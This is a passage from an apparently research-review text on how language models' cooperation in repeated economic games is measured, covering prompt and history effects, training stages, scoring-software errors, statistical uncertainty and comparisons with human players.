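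The researchers told five of the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which contain no information about how anyone plays. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly discounted the random scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B also cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. So for some models, a mention of similarity works partly as a cue to cooperate.

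Cooperation also depended on how researchers computed a real similarity score. It was about 2% when they based the score on how often two models gave the same answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. It rose to about 62% when the models judged their similarity themselves, using each other's answers and explanations on the same questions. These rates follow from average payoffs of 1.02 and 1.62 points, because the overall cooperation rate in this game equals the average payoff minus 1.

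Testing whether such an effect lasts once the players see each other's moves takes a repeated game. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a 20-round public goods game between two players. In each round, each player could put up to 10 points into a pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. In one condition the prompt called the opponent "another AI agent", and in the other it falsely gave the opponent the model's own name.

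The prompts also told each model to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave it no priority. The researchers then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, without asking for reasoning or reminding the models each round who the opponent was. For games in which both players had the same priority, the table shows how much a model's average contribution changed, in points per round, when the prompt gave its own name.

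| Model | Collective, first version | Collective, reworded | Selfish, first version | Selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first version, models with the collective instruction gave less when they thought they were facing themselves, and models with the selfish instruction gave more. Among games with mixed instructions, the largest shift was about 4 points out of 10. Most of the effect disappeared in the second version, and the direction reversed for Llama under both instructions and for Qwen3 under the selfish one. Long and Teplica say that the changes carried over between versions, but that holds better for GPT-4o and Claude than for Llama and Qwen3. Models with neutral instructions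 changed by about half a point or less in both versions.

A third experiment had four real copies of a model play each other. Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction gave up to 2.5 points more when the prompt named it as the opponent, whereas it had given less when that name was false. The group had also grown from two players to four, so the change may not be due to the name being true. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons in that experiment were statistically significant. The evidence is enough to show that naming the opponent can change a score, but not to predict the direction.

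### Showing more of the past

Suppose a player defects whenever its log includes a defection by its partner. If the partner defects once every 50 rounds and the log covers the last two rounds, the player defects in 4% of rounds. If the log covers the last 80 rounds, the player never cooperates again after the partner's first defection. The length of the history window can therefore change a score a lot without changing the player's rule.

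Something similar happens with real models. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had copies of seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) play four games, and showed them between 0 and 80 past rounds. The prompts stated a 99% chance of another round and asked the models to aim for long-term rewards. The table gives some of the cooperation rates.

| Game and model | 2 rounds shown | 3 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
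|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1% | 84.9% | 36.2% | 23.4% | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 75.4% | 77.0% | 50.4% | 23.1% | 7.3% | 4.0% |
| Public goods, Llama 4 Scout | 82.6% | 75.8% | 71.3% | 63.1% | 57.1% | 45.8% |
| Traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 88.9% | 64.0% | 50.2% | 34.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
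| Trust game, Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 39.2% | 40.2% | 39.3% | 38.3% | 34.8% |

Liu and colleagues report that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, an effect they call the memory curse. The printed rates broadly support that count, though it includes Mistral-7B in the trust game, where cooperation was low throughout and hardly fell. Cooperation was often even lower with no history at all. Llama 3.3 70B always or nearly always contributed to the public good when it saw at least one past round, but only 2.9% of the time when it saw none.

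Each setting had just three runs, and in some settings the results varied widely. The standard deviation was 24 points for Llama 4 Scout in the public goods game with 80 rounds shown. The paper is also unclear about how long the games lasted. It describes 500 rounds of play, but also says that each game continued after each round with a probability of 0.99, up to a maximum of 500 rounds, which would give an average of about 99.

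### Whether the length or the content of the record matters

A longer log makes the prompt longer, so models might lose track of it. To test this, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the trust game's log but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models, which rules out prompt length as the sole cause of the drop in cooperation. However, the invented rounds also showed each model a partner that had nearly always cooperated. A model that returns cooperation should cooperate more with such a partner, so the recovery partly shows that the models respond to their partner's behavior.

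Another experiment gave players in the same public goods game different history windows. One copy of GPT-OSS-20B saw two past rounds, and its two partners saw 80. The short-window copy cooperated 33 points more than its partners did. This is good evidence that the window itself affects a player's choices, because simple reciprocity would have produced the opposite gap. The short-window copy played with two long-window players, who cooperated less, while each of them played with only one.

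Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of forward-looking reasoning. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on public goods answers that focused on the long term. With 80 rounds shown, its cooperation rose in all four games, by 14.7 to 79.3 points, and three of those games were not in the fine-tuning data. But 98% of the answers selected for training ended in cooperation, so the training may have taught the model to cooperate as well as to look ahead. The researchers acknowledge that they reduced this possibility but didn't eliminate it.

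They also had models answer without writing out their reasoning. With 80 rounds shown, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of one game without written reasoning and in 6.9% of rounds with it. The researchers picked the game with the most extreme result for each model, so this shows how large the effect can get rather than its typical size. Still, it qualifies the earlier finding that extended thinking made little difference in *CoopEval* and in Affonso's study. Those games were much shorter, so the models had far fewer past defections to reason about.

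### Why a small change in the window may do nothing

Tewolde and colleagues found little effect when they varied the window in *CoopEval* from two to four rounds. This fits the results of *The Memory Curse*, where going from two visible rounds to three lowered cooperation by about 3 points on average, and the change was 5 points or less in 21 of the 28 combinations. The steep declines mostly came with longer windows.

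*CoopEval*'s games are also short. With an 80% chance of another round, a game lasts five rounds on average. In the first three rounds, which make up about 49% of all rounds played, a model sees the same log whether the window is two or four, because no more than two rounds have passed. A check limited to small windows and short games can therefore show that a benchmark's exact setting doesn't matter much, but not that models are insensitive to history.

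### Does training change the effect of history?

A follow-up, *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), compared models at successive stages of training. From each of seven families of small open-weight models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it tested a base model, which has mainly learned to predict text; a version after supervised fine-tuning on example answers; and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each of the 21 models played seven games for 200 rounds, with either 2 or 40 past rounds visible.

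In the six games with two moves, increasing the visible rounds from 2 to 40 lowered average cooperation by 1.2 points for the base models, 8.1 after supervised fine-tuning, and 10.9 after preference or reward training. Cooperation fell in all seven families at both later stages, but it rose slightly or stayed level in five of the seven base models.

Most of the extra decline, an average of 6.9 points, appears after supervised fine-tuning. With only seven families, the 95% confidence interval calculated from the printed spread is wide, at roughly 0.2 to 13.7 points, and only just excludes zero. The further decline from supervised fine-tuning to the last stage is 2.8 points and could be chance. One family, InternLM2, shows the opposite pattern, with its base model losing 7.6 points and its later versions losing 2.3 and 2.8.

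The base models are also awkward to compare against. In the public goods game with 40 rounds visible, three of the seven contributed at least 98% of the time at every payoff setting, so their choices could vary little with the history. Excluding those three families reduces the average extra decline after supervised fine-tuning from 6.9 to 4.6 points. The same families account for the finding that fine-tuned models contribute less than base models. In the other four families, the base models contributed about 27% of the time and the fine-tuned ones about 38%.

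That explanation doesn't cover the common-pool game, where players choose how much of a shared resource to take. In that game, six of the seven model families showed less restraint after supervised fine-tuning. Still, the explanation shows that an average over families can hide whether training made models less cooperative or only less fixed in their answers.

### How strongly scores follow the payoffs

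*CoopShift* also tests responses to incentives. The researchers ran each game with four payoff settings, ordered from most to least favourable to cooperation. They fitted a straight line to the four cooperation rates and measured how far the line fell, in percentage points. The table, which excludes the trust game, gives the average cooperation rate at each training stage with 40 rounds visible, followed by this drop. For the traveler's dilemma, the rate is the average price named, scaled so that the lowest allowed price is 0% and the highest is 100%.

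| Game | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58%, drop 2.9 | 38%, drop 9.8 | 37%, drop 10.5 |
| Common pool | 65%, drop 2.6 | 31%, drop 4.6 | 23%, drop 4.2 |
| Donation (pay to benefit two others) | 54%, drop −0.2 | 14%, drop 1.8 | 10%, drop 2.3 |
| Volunteer's dilemma (one volunteer is enough) | 76%, drop 9.8 | 47%, drop 10.2 | 40%, drop 12.8 |
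| Assurance (a project needs enough participants) | 87%, drop 0.0 | 76%, drop 7.7 | 78%, drop 12.0 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 40%, drop 1.7 | 67%, drop −0.3 | 62%, drop 2.2 |

Later stages respond more to payoffs in the first five games, but most of the responses are small. In the donation game, cooperation changed by about 2 points when the total benefit to others fell from 2.4 to 1.1 times the donor's cost. The models may have had no strategic reason to change. The grim-trigger threshold rose from 0.42 to 0.91 across the settings but stayed below the continuation probability of 0.99 stated in the prompt, so cooperation remained possible in equilibrium throughout. Such a small change is weak responsiveness by the standard of human behaviour, but it is not a mistake in theory.

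In the traveler's dilemma, models from later training stages name much higher prices than base models do, which counts as more cooperative. In the other games in the table, they cooperate less than base models. Someone who used only the traveler's dilemma would conclude that post-training makes models more cooperative.

Moving from one round to many can also reverse which models cooperate more. In the volunteer's dilemma, models trained on preferences or rewards volunteered 2.7 points more than the supervised versions in a one-shot game, but 7.3 points less in repeated play. The difference moved in the same direction in all seven model families. In the public goods game, their 8.6-point lead in the one-shot version became a 0.8-point deficit in repeated play, though two families moved in the opposite direction.

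Liu and colleagues then separated the effect of a possible future from that of the moves actually played. They gave the models the same invented histories with one of two prompts and asked for a single decision. In one prompt, they told the models that this was the last round. In the other, they told them that there was a 99% chance of another round, that the move would be visible in future rounds, and that the goal was long-run points.

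The possibility of a future raised restraint in the common-pool game from 43.9% to 59.0%, but it left public goods contributions at about 73%. It lowered prices in the traveler's dilemma by 12.6 points, which made those choices less cooperative. A player in the last round of the public goods game always earns more by keeping its points, so the 73% contribution rate can't be an investment in future cooperation. It could come from concern for the others, habit or a misunderstanding. Because the second prompt changes three things at once, we also can't tell which of them caused the differences in the other games.

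### Contributing when nothing is at risk

These explanations are easier to separate in a game where contributing sometimes helps nobody. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, everyone lost it with probability p, the risk level.

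If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of 40(1 − p). The group therefore does better on average by reaching the target when p is above 0.5 and by contributing nothing when p is below 0.5. At p = 0 there is no loss to prevent, so contributors lose money and nobody gains.

Copies of five models played together at eleven risk levels, ten times each. Four of the models contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero, while Grok 4.20 contributed far more than its share. The table shows average contributions per player with the standard prompt and with a neutral prompt in which only the player's own final cash mattered.

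| Model | Standard prompt, p = 0 | Standard prompt, p = 0.1 and 0.9 combined | Own cash, p = 0 | Own cash, p = 0.1 | Own cash, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

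With the standard prompt, four of the five models contributed even at zero risk. Huynh and colleagues call a contribution that barely changes across risk levels a "default". They use the term only to describe behaviour and make no claim about how a model reasons.

The standard prompt gives models some reason to contribute even at zero risk. It states that the group "must" reach the target but not what the player's goal is, so a model could take the target as an instruction. Replacing the loaded words with neutral ones barely changed zero-risk contributions, which counts against that explanation, although the target stayed in the prompt. Stating the player's goal had a much larger effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite then contributed almost nothing at zero risk, so their earlier contributions don't show that they were unable to respond to incentives.

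Even with the goal stated, those two models paid a full share when the risk was 10%, where keeping the money earns an expected 36 units if nobody contributes. Strong risk aversion could justify this, because a player who loses the gamble is left with nothing. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a low contribution at low risk to a full share at high risk. The researchers tested only one wording of the goal, so other wordings may have different effects.

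### Default cooperation and strategic cooperation

Suppose one player always contributes an equal share, and another does so only when the risk is high enough to make it worthwhile. If a benchmark uses only a 90% risk, the two players will have identical records. The same problem arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma if every opponent cooperates and the continuation probability is always high. A high score in these conditions could come from a strategy that weighs the consequences or from a habit that ignores them. The two would behave very differently if contributing became useless or a partner began to exploit them.

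Huynh and colleagues looked for this difference by grouping one model with five programmed partners. In some games the partners never contributed, so the group couldn't reach the target. In others they always contributed 4 units, so the group reached it without the model. In both cases, the best play was to contribute nothing. A model that hasn't been told its partners are programmed might sensibly contribute until their behavior is clear, but any contribution after the target is met or out of reach is wasted.

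Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna wasted at most about 1 unit per game after that point. Qwen3 235B wasted 12.1 units with partners who never contributed and 8.1 with the generous ones, while Grok 4.20 wasted 11.1 and 16.2 respectively. The prompt showed each player's past contributions but not the running total, so some contributions made after the group had met the target may be arithmetic errors.

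The first three models therefore adjusted to what their partners did, but hardly at all to how much was at risk. The type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok 4.20, while the risk level, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. If a model had played the best response throughout, risk would have explained half of the variation.

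Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason. In separate questions, the same three models mostly identified which plan had the higher average payoff at each risk level, paying a full share or paying nothing. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

A default can still serve a group well. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed an equal share, which gave the group the best possible result whenever the risk was above 50%, and its groups reached the target in every game. Grok 4.20's groups also always reached the target, but they kept contributing long afterwards. Across all risk levels, Grok's players ended with an expected 5 units each, compared with 20 for Gemini's.

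## Audits of transcripts, scoring code and statistics

Every score depends on software that reads a model's answers, records its moves and calculates a result. A fault in the software can look like a trait of the model. Finding such faults requires comparing the recorded moves with the model's original answers.

For their benchmark, Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran 1,855 games among seven models in February 2026, including 400 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. After publishing the results, they went back to the raw transcripts and released a corrected version that withdrew several of their main findings.

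### Empty answers that became defections

The benchmark limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Reasoning models use some of these tokens for hidden reasoning before they write a visible answer. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking often reached the limit and returned nothing. The program recorded this as a defection and continued the game without reporting an error.

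This happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 Prisoner's Dilemma moves. That left 422 moves in which it could cooperate, so its recorded cooperation rate couldn't exceed 22%. GPT-5 Mini returned 19 empty answers, and the other five models in the table returned none.

| Rounds | Answers that weren't empty | Cooperation in those answers | Cooperation as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 94.9% | 94.5% | 89.7% |
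| 3–4 | 90.1% | 95.4% | 85.9% |
| 5–6 | 87.4% | 93.8% | 82.0% |
| 7–8 | 85.5% | 93.0% | 79.5% |
| 9–10 | 85.1% | 89.4% | 76.1% |
| 11–15 | 84.9% | 89.5% | 76.0% |

Recorded cooperation fell by almost 14 points over the game, but cooperation in actual answers fell by only 5. The rest of the drop came from an increase in empty answers. They probably increased partly because the log of past rounds gets longer as the game goes on. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), which studies a different task, describes how a longer prompt can make a reasoning model think for longer and run out of tokens.

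The fault got worse during the game, so it looked like a change of strategy. Over 90% of Kimi K2's answers in the last five rounds were empty, but the first version of the paper described the fall in its recorded cooperation, from 77% to 5%, as "strategic defection timing".

### How the false moves affected other models

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also rated the models on their head-to-head results, much as chess players are rated. The program had made Kimi K2 defect, while the other models mostly cooperated, so they kept losing points to Kimi K2 and never won a Prisoner's Dilemma against it.

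Removing Kimi K2 raised the other six models' ratings by 116 to 144 points, mostly because the ratings average 1,500 and Kimi K2's inflated rating (about 2,290, inferred from the other six) had pushed the others down. Among the six, only the top two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, swapped places, and they are 8 points apart in the corrected ratings.

The damage varied more between models in the benchmark's bluffing game. Each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which of the other player's claims to challenge. The program replaced empty answers with a claim of 1, which never counts as a bluff. It did this for 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves and 86% of GPT-5 Mini's. Removing those two models lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rating by 43 points and the other four models' ratings by roughly 150 to 175, which moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from below Gemini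 2.0 Flash to above it.

### The validity mask and its limits

Pechon-Elkins and Chun created a validity mask to separate real moves from invented ones. A move is valid if the recorded action matches the one they can recover from the model's original answer. Empty answers always fail, and so do cut-off answers whose action the program overwrote. A model keeps its rating in a game only if at least half of its moves are valid. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of valid moves was 21.7% for Kimi K2, 77.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 99% for GPT-5 Mini and 100% for each of the other four models.

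The choice of cutoff can determine which models are rated. *Seeking in Space* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, leaves a result out of its rankings when more than 15% of a model's answers are incomplete. Under a similar rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top-rated model in the corrected Prisoner's Dilemma, would have had no rating. The cooperation rates in the table above exclude only empty answers, so they still include the moves by Gemini 2.5 Flash that failed the mask.

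A mask can't show what a model would have done in the missing moves. Kimi K2 answered only when its reasoning was short enough, and it might have chosen differently after thinking for longer. The overall cooperation rate could be anywhere from the recorded 80.4%, if every empty answer had been a defection, to 93.1%, if every one had been cooperation. For Kimi K2 alone, the range is 78 points wide, so Pechon-Elkins and Chun were right to withdraw its results instead of trying to correct them.

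Masking false moves also doesn't remove their effect on the other player. If a model saw a false defection in its log and defected in return, the mask would keep that second defection because the model did choose it. This could explain part of the 5-point fall in valid cooperation.

Dropping whole games avoids the problem. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) planned games for 19,200 pairs of players and dropped the 39 pairs with at least one malformed answer. This works well when so few games are affected, but it would have removed nearly all of Kimi K2's games.

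### What to do with an unreadable answer

It is better to prevent missing answers than to exclude them later. *Same question, different history* (2026), which tested models outside games, had a similar problem. The reasoning model GLM-5.1 gave complete answers only about 23% of the time, and turning off its reasoning raised this to about 95%. In a cooperation benchmark, that fix could change the behaviour being measured, so a higher token limit is safer. Some answers may still be missing. In *The Copy Ceiling*, between 1.8% and 5.4% were, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192.

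Researchers then have to decide how to score what is left. Ye and colleagues record a defection, a rule they call conservative. Han and colleagues do the same after two failed retries, but require that no more than 2% of the moves in a run be recorded this way. They point out that the rule can only lower the measured cooperation rate.

That makes the rule cautious for a claim that models cooperate a lot, but not for a claim that a new wording reduces cooperation, because the new wording might just produce more unreadable answers. Han and colleagues' 2% limit keeps the direct effect far too small to explain the large differences they found.

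Other defaults would produce different errors. The prompt for a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) gives "cooperate" as the default move. If Pechon-Elkins and Chun's program had used that default, Kimi K2 would have scored at least 78% instead of at most 22%. In their auction game, the default bid was half the item's value to the bidder, which is also the equilibrium bid. The program used this default for 88.8% of Kimi K2's bids, so Kimi K2 seemed to play perfectly even though it mostly failed to answer.

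*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) is stricter. Its software asks the model once more and, if that also fails, marks the round as failed and leaves it out of the statistics. It never guesses a move from words in the answer. Such guessing went wrong in the auction game, where the program sometimes took the first number in a model's text as its bid.

But a strict parser can also produce misleading scores. *Seeking in Space* accepts an answer that lacks one required field if its meaning is still clear. Without that rule, the model Kimi-VL would have scored 6.5 instead of 33.1. Readers can judge such choices only if researchers report how often each rule applied for each model and condition.

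### Errors in the rules and the analysis

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found errors unrelated to unreadable answers. One was the comparison with constant defection, covered earlier, which assumed a known ending. The first version of their paper described a random game length of 7 to 15 rounds and a maximum known to the players, but the program had neither.

The paper also gave the wrong payoffs for the bluffing game. Based on those payoffs, it set a target of bluffing 34% of the time when a player's number is 3 or lower, and it reported that the models came within 4% of that target. With the payoffs the program used, the equilibrium rate is 67%. In their actual answers, the models bluffed 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the round, but the default claims of 1 pulled the recorded rate down to about 34%. Together, the two errors made the results appear to match the theory, which probably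 made both errors harder to notice.

Another error reversed the result of an experiment on wording. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had two models play the bluffing game with the original prompt, a formal description and a minimal one. The first version reported that bluffing disappeared with both new prompts, because the analysis code read past rounds from a part of the log that was blank for those prompts. With no data, the code produced a bluffing rate of zero. The corrected rates, again for numbers of 3 or lower, are very different.

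| Model | Original prompt | Formal prompt | Minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 7.9% | 67.4% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.8% | 58.9% | 57.7% |

The new prompts greatly increased bluffing by GPT-4o Mini but made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5. It isn't clear which change mattered, because the new prompts dropped the word "bluff" and also displayed the range of allowed claims differently. The error was in the code that analysed the recorded moves. A validity mask wouldn't have caught it, because 1,199 of the 1,200 moves were valid.

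Automatic checks can catch some of these faults. Han and colleagues' software releases a results table only if every combination of conditions has the right number of games and the recorded payoffs match the intended scale. They note that their checks of the payoffs and moves don't show whether the models understood the game.

### Testing whether the model understands the game

Fontana and colleagues (2024) tested models' understanding directly by quizzing them in every round of three 100-round games. The questions included what the highest and lowest payoffs were, which move a player had made in a particular round, and how often each player had made each move. The researchers revised the prompt using only Llama 2's answers, but Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 also did well on the quiz with the final version.

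These questions test whether a model can find facts in the prompt. None is about which plan would earn more, so a model could answer them all correctly without seeing how its moves might affect a partner. Even a correct answer about the better plan wouldn't mean that a model uses that knowledge when it plays, as the results from Huynh and colleagues' shared-risk game show.

Fontana and colleagues also used a test of understanding to choose the history window. They had Llama 2 play against an opponent that always defected, so defecting was the only sensible response. When Llama 2 could see the full log, it switched to defection after 5 to 10 rounds, but then began to cooperate again and did so in every round after about round 50. When it could see only the last 10 rounds, it kept defecting. The researchers therefore used a 10-round window for all three models, although the window's length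 made little difference to Llama 3 and GPT-3.5.

This reduces the risk of mistaking the model's confusion for generosity, but it also means choosing the setting in which the model behaves as expected. Llama 2's scores therefore apply only to short logs. Its failure with long logs is also a finding about the model, and it matters because an agent in real use might well have a long log.

With this prompt, all three models cooperated more when their opponents did. Llama 2 hardly cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40% of the time, but its cooperation rate rose steeply above that level. GPT-3.5's rate changed more gradually, and it didn't always cooperate even with an opponent that always cooperated. Llama 3 cooperated almost every time with an opponent that always cooperated, but mostly defected against all others.

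The opponents chose their moves at random, so the models couldn't influence them and would have earned the most points by always defecting. The prompt didn't tell the models that the opponents played randomly, so they may have cooperated because they reasonably believed the opponent would respond to their moves. The comprehension questions didn't test whether they believed this.

### Checking that a story describes the intended game

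It is easy to check whether a payoff table is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but harder to check whether a story is one. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) found this in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, when they asked people and a language model to write stories that gave both sides the incentives of a Prisoner's Dilemma and to explain how each story did so.

The researchers rejected 34 of the 80 stories that paid crowdworkers wrote, even after improving the instructions several times. Many described other games, such as the stag hunt, in which a player does best by cooperating if the other player cooperates. A model that cooperates in a stag hunt may be purely self-interested, so counting its choice as cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma would be a mistake. Many of the stories they accepted also needed heavy editing.

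OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an early instruction-following model, did worse. Three contractors checked its 400 stories and rejected 264 by majority vote. The researchers then checked 20 Prisoner's Dilemma stories themselves and disagreed with the contractors on at least one question in 85% of them. The sample is small, and a disagreement doesn't always mean the story describes the wrong game. Still, the 136 accepted stories probably include many faulty ones.

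These faults limit what the test results can show. Chan and colleagues found no significant difference in the models' choices between one-off and repeated interactions. The models may have ignored whether an interaction was repeated, but some of the stories may also have lacked the incentives that make repetition matter. Newer models can probably write better stories, but someone still needs to check the incentives in each one.

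### Why 300 decisions can carry the information of 37

Even with perfect records, a cooperation rate can easily seem more precise than it is. A model that cooperates in round 4 will often cooperate in round 5 too, because it is following the same plan with the same partner. The second decision adds little new information.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of decisions per game and ρ is the correlation between decisions in the same game. At ρ = 0, decisions in the same game are no more alike than decisions in different games. At ρ = 1, they are identical. Dividing the number of decisions by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

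Suppose a model plays 30 games of 10 rounds, and the correlation between decisions in the same game is 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 300 decisions carry as much information as about 37 independent ones. If the model cooperates half the time, treating all 300 as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 percentage points, but the correct interval is about ±16.

Longer games barely increase the effective sample size. Twenty rounds per game would give 600 decisions, but the design effect would rise to 16.2, and the effective sample size would still be 37. Playing 60 games of 10 rounds would double it to 73. Decisions far apart in a game may be less alike than those close together, so extra rounds can help a little more than this.

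In their results for GPT-5.2 with differently formatted personas, Ye and colleagues treat each game as one observation, and their interval for the 75-point drop in cooperation is about ±13 points. Each persona had 600 decisions, from 30 two-player games of ten rounds each. Treating the decisions as independent would have given an interval of only ±3.5 points. The difference implies a within-game correlation of nearly 0.7 among decisions made under the bulleted persona.

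Pechon-Elkins and Chun resample whole games for some of their estimates, but not for the cooperation rates in the first table of this section. For rounds 11 to 15, they report a standard error of 0.5 points, which assumes 3,397 independent decisions. If decisions within the same game had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, still far too small to explain the gap between 89.5% and 76.0%.

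The same issue arises when researchers ask a model each test question several times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing model evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple when the analysis accounts for this.

Occasionally, decisions within a game are negatively correlated. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, 80% of Qwen players and 86% of players using IBM's Granite changed their move every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma when they couldn't send messages. A player that does this cooperates in exactly five rounds out of ten, so its rate never varies between games. Treating its decisions as independent would then overstate the uncertainty. Calculating one rate per game and measuring how much those rates vary gives a sound interval whether the correlation is positive or negative,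 although the interval covers only chance variation under one wording of one game.

### Comparing many models

Each additional model adds more pairs to compare, and Affonso's 25 models make 300. If all 25 were equally cooperative, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would still produce about 15 false differences.

Ye and colleagues use the Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding. The strongest result must have a p-value below 5% divided by the number of comparisons, and the threshold then relaxes step by step for the others. Suppose each model played 30 games like those in the example above and cooperated about half the time. For a single planned comparison, two models would have to differ by about 23 points to pass. With 300 comparisons, the largest gap would have to be about 44 points. The required gaps can be smaller if the models face the same opponents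 with the same random settings.

Another method, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* used it for 96 comparisons of play with and without messages. Messages made play more stable in 71 of them and less stable in 5.

Ratings based on wins need even more games. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate that it would take at least 356 games between two models to reliably detect a 50-point rating difference, at which the stronger model wins about 57% of the time. They ran 10 to 18 games per pair, so they make no claims about individual pairs.

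When a claim is about how two traits are related across models, each model counts as one observation, so playing more games doesn't increase the sample size. In the first version of their paper, Pechon-Elkins and Chun reported a correlation of −0.95 between ratings in the bluffing game and ratings in a game about giving clues to a partner, which they interpreted as a trade-off between adversarial and empathic skills. After they removed the invalid results, only four models had ratings in both games. There are just 24 ways to pair four ratings with four others, so even a perfect correlation would have had a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, in their test, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

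## Comparisons with human players and with behaviour outside the game

Accurate records and error margins show how a model played one game. People often also want to use the score to justify substituting models for human participants, or to predict how a model will act at work. Both uses need evidence from outside the benchmark.

### Keeping a partner or changing partners

People tend to cooperate more with a partner they will meet again. In a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, people played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Those who kept the same partner cooperated 56.1% of the time, and those whose partners changed between rounds cooperated 28.5% of the time.

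In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) gave five small open models a similar choice, with payoffs of (4, 3, 1, 0) and moves called blue and yellow. They told each model in the prompt that it was a human decision-maker with limited ability to work out the best strategy.

| Player | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
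| Microsoft's Phi Mini MoE | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| Google's Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |

No model came close to the 28-point drop. Gemma's cooperation fell the most, by 5 points, while Phi and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more when partners changed. Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both conditions.

Averaged over the two conditions, Phi cooperated 39% of the time and people 42%. A benchmark that mixed both kinds of partner would give Phi a nearly human score, even though Phi and people responded to the change of partner in opposite directions.

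Matching people's average is weak evidence that a model behaves like them, because many processes can produce the same number. A weighted coin that came up "cooperate" 42% of the time would match the average, but its cooperation rate would stay the same when the partner changed. Researchers who use models in place of people also usually want to know how behaviour would change, such as whether a new rule would increase cooperation.

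The study is too small to support many conclusions about individual models. Gao and Raffo leave independent repeat runs to future work, so each rate seems to come from a single 100-round game. Chance could explain Phi's rise, but it is less likely to explain why all five models failed to show such a large drop.

The two conditions differed in other ways besides the partner. With changing partners, the model played against an agent without memory, and the model's prompt left out the history with a particular opponent. Phi's payoffs imply that the other player cooperated about a third of the time in the first condition and over 60% of the time in the second.

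### Similar levels, different patterns

A larger study, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), tested 12 open models, most of them 30 times in each repeated game. Average cooperation in human studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma ranges from 20% to 50%. All 12 models fell outside that range, with two cooperating at most 7% of the time and the other ten at least 73%.

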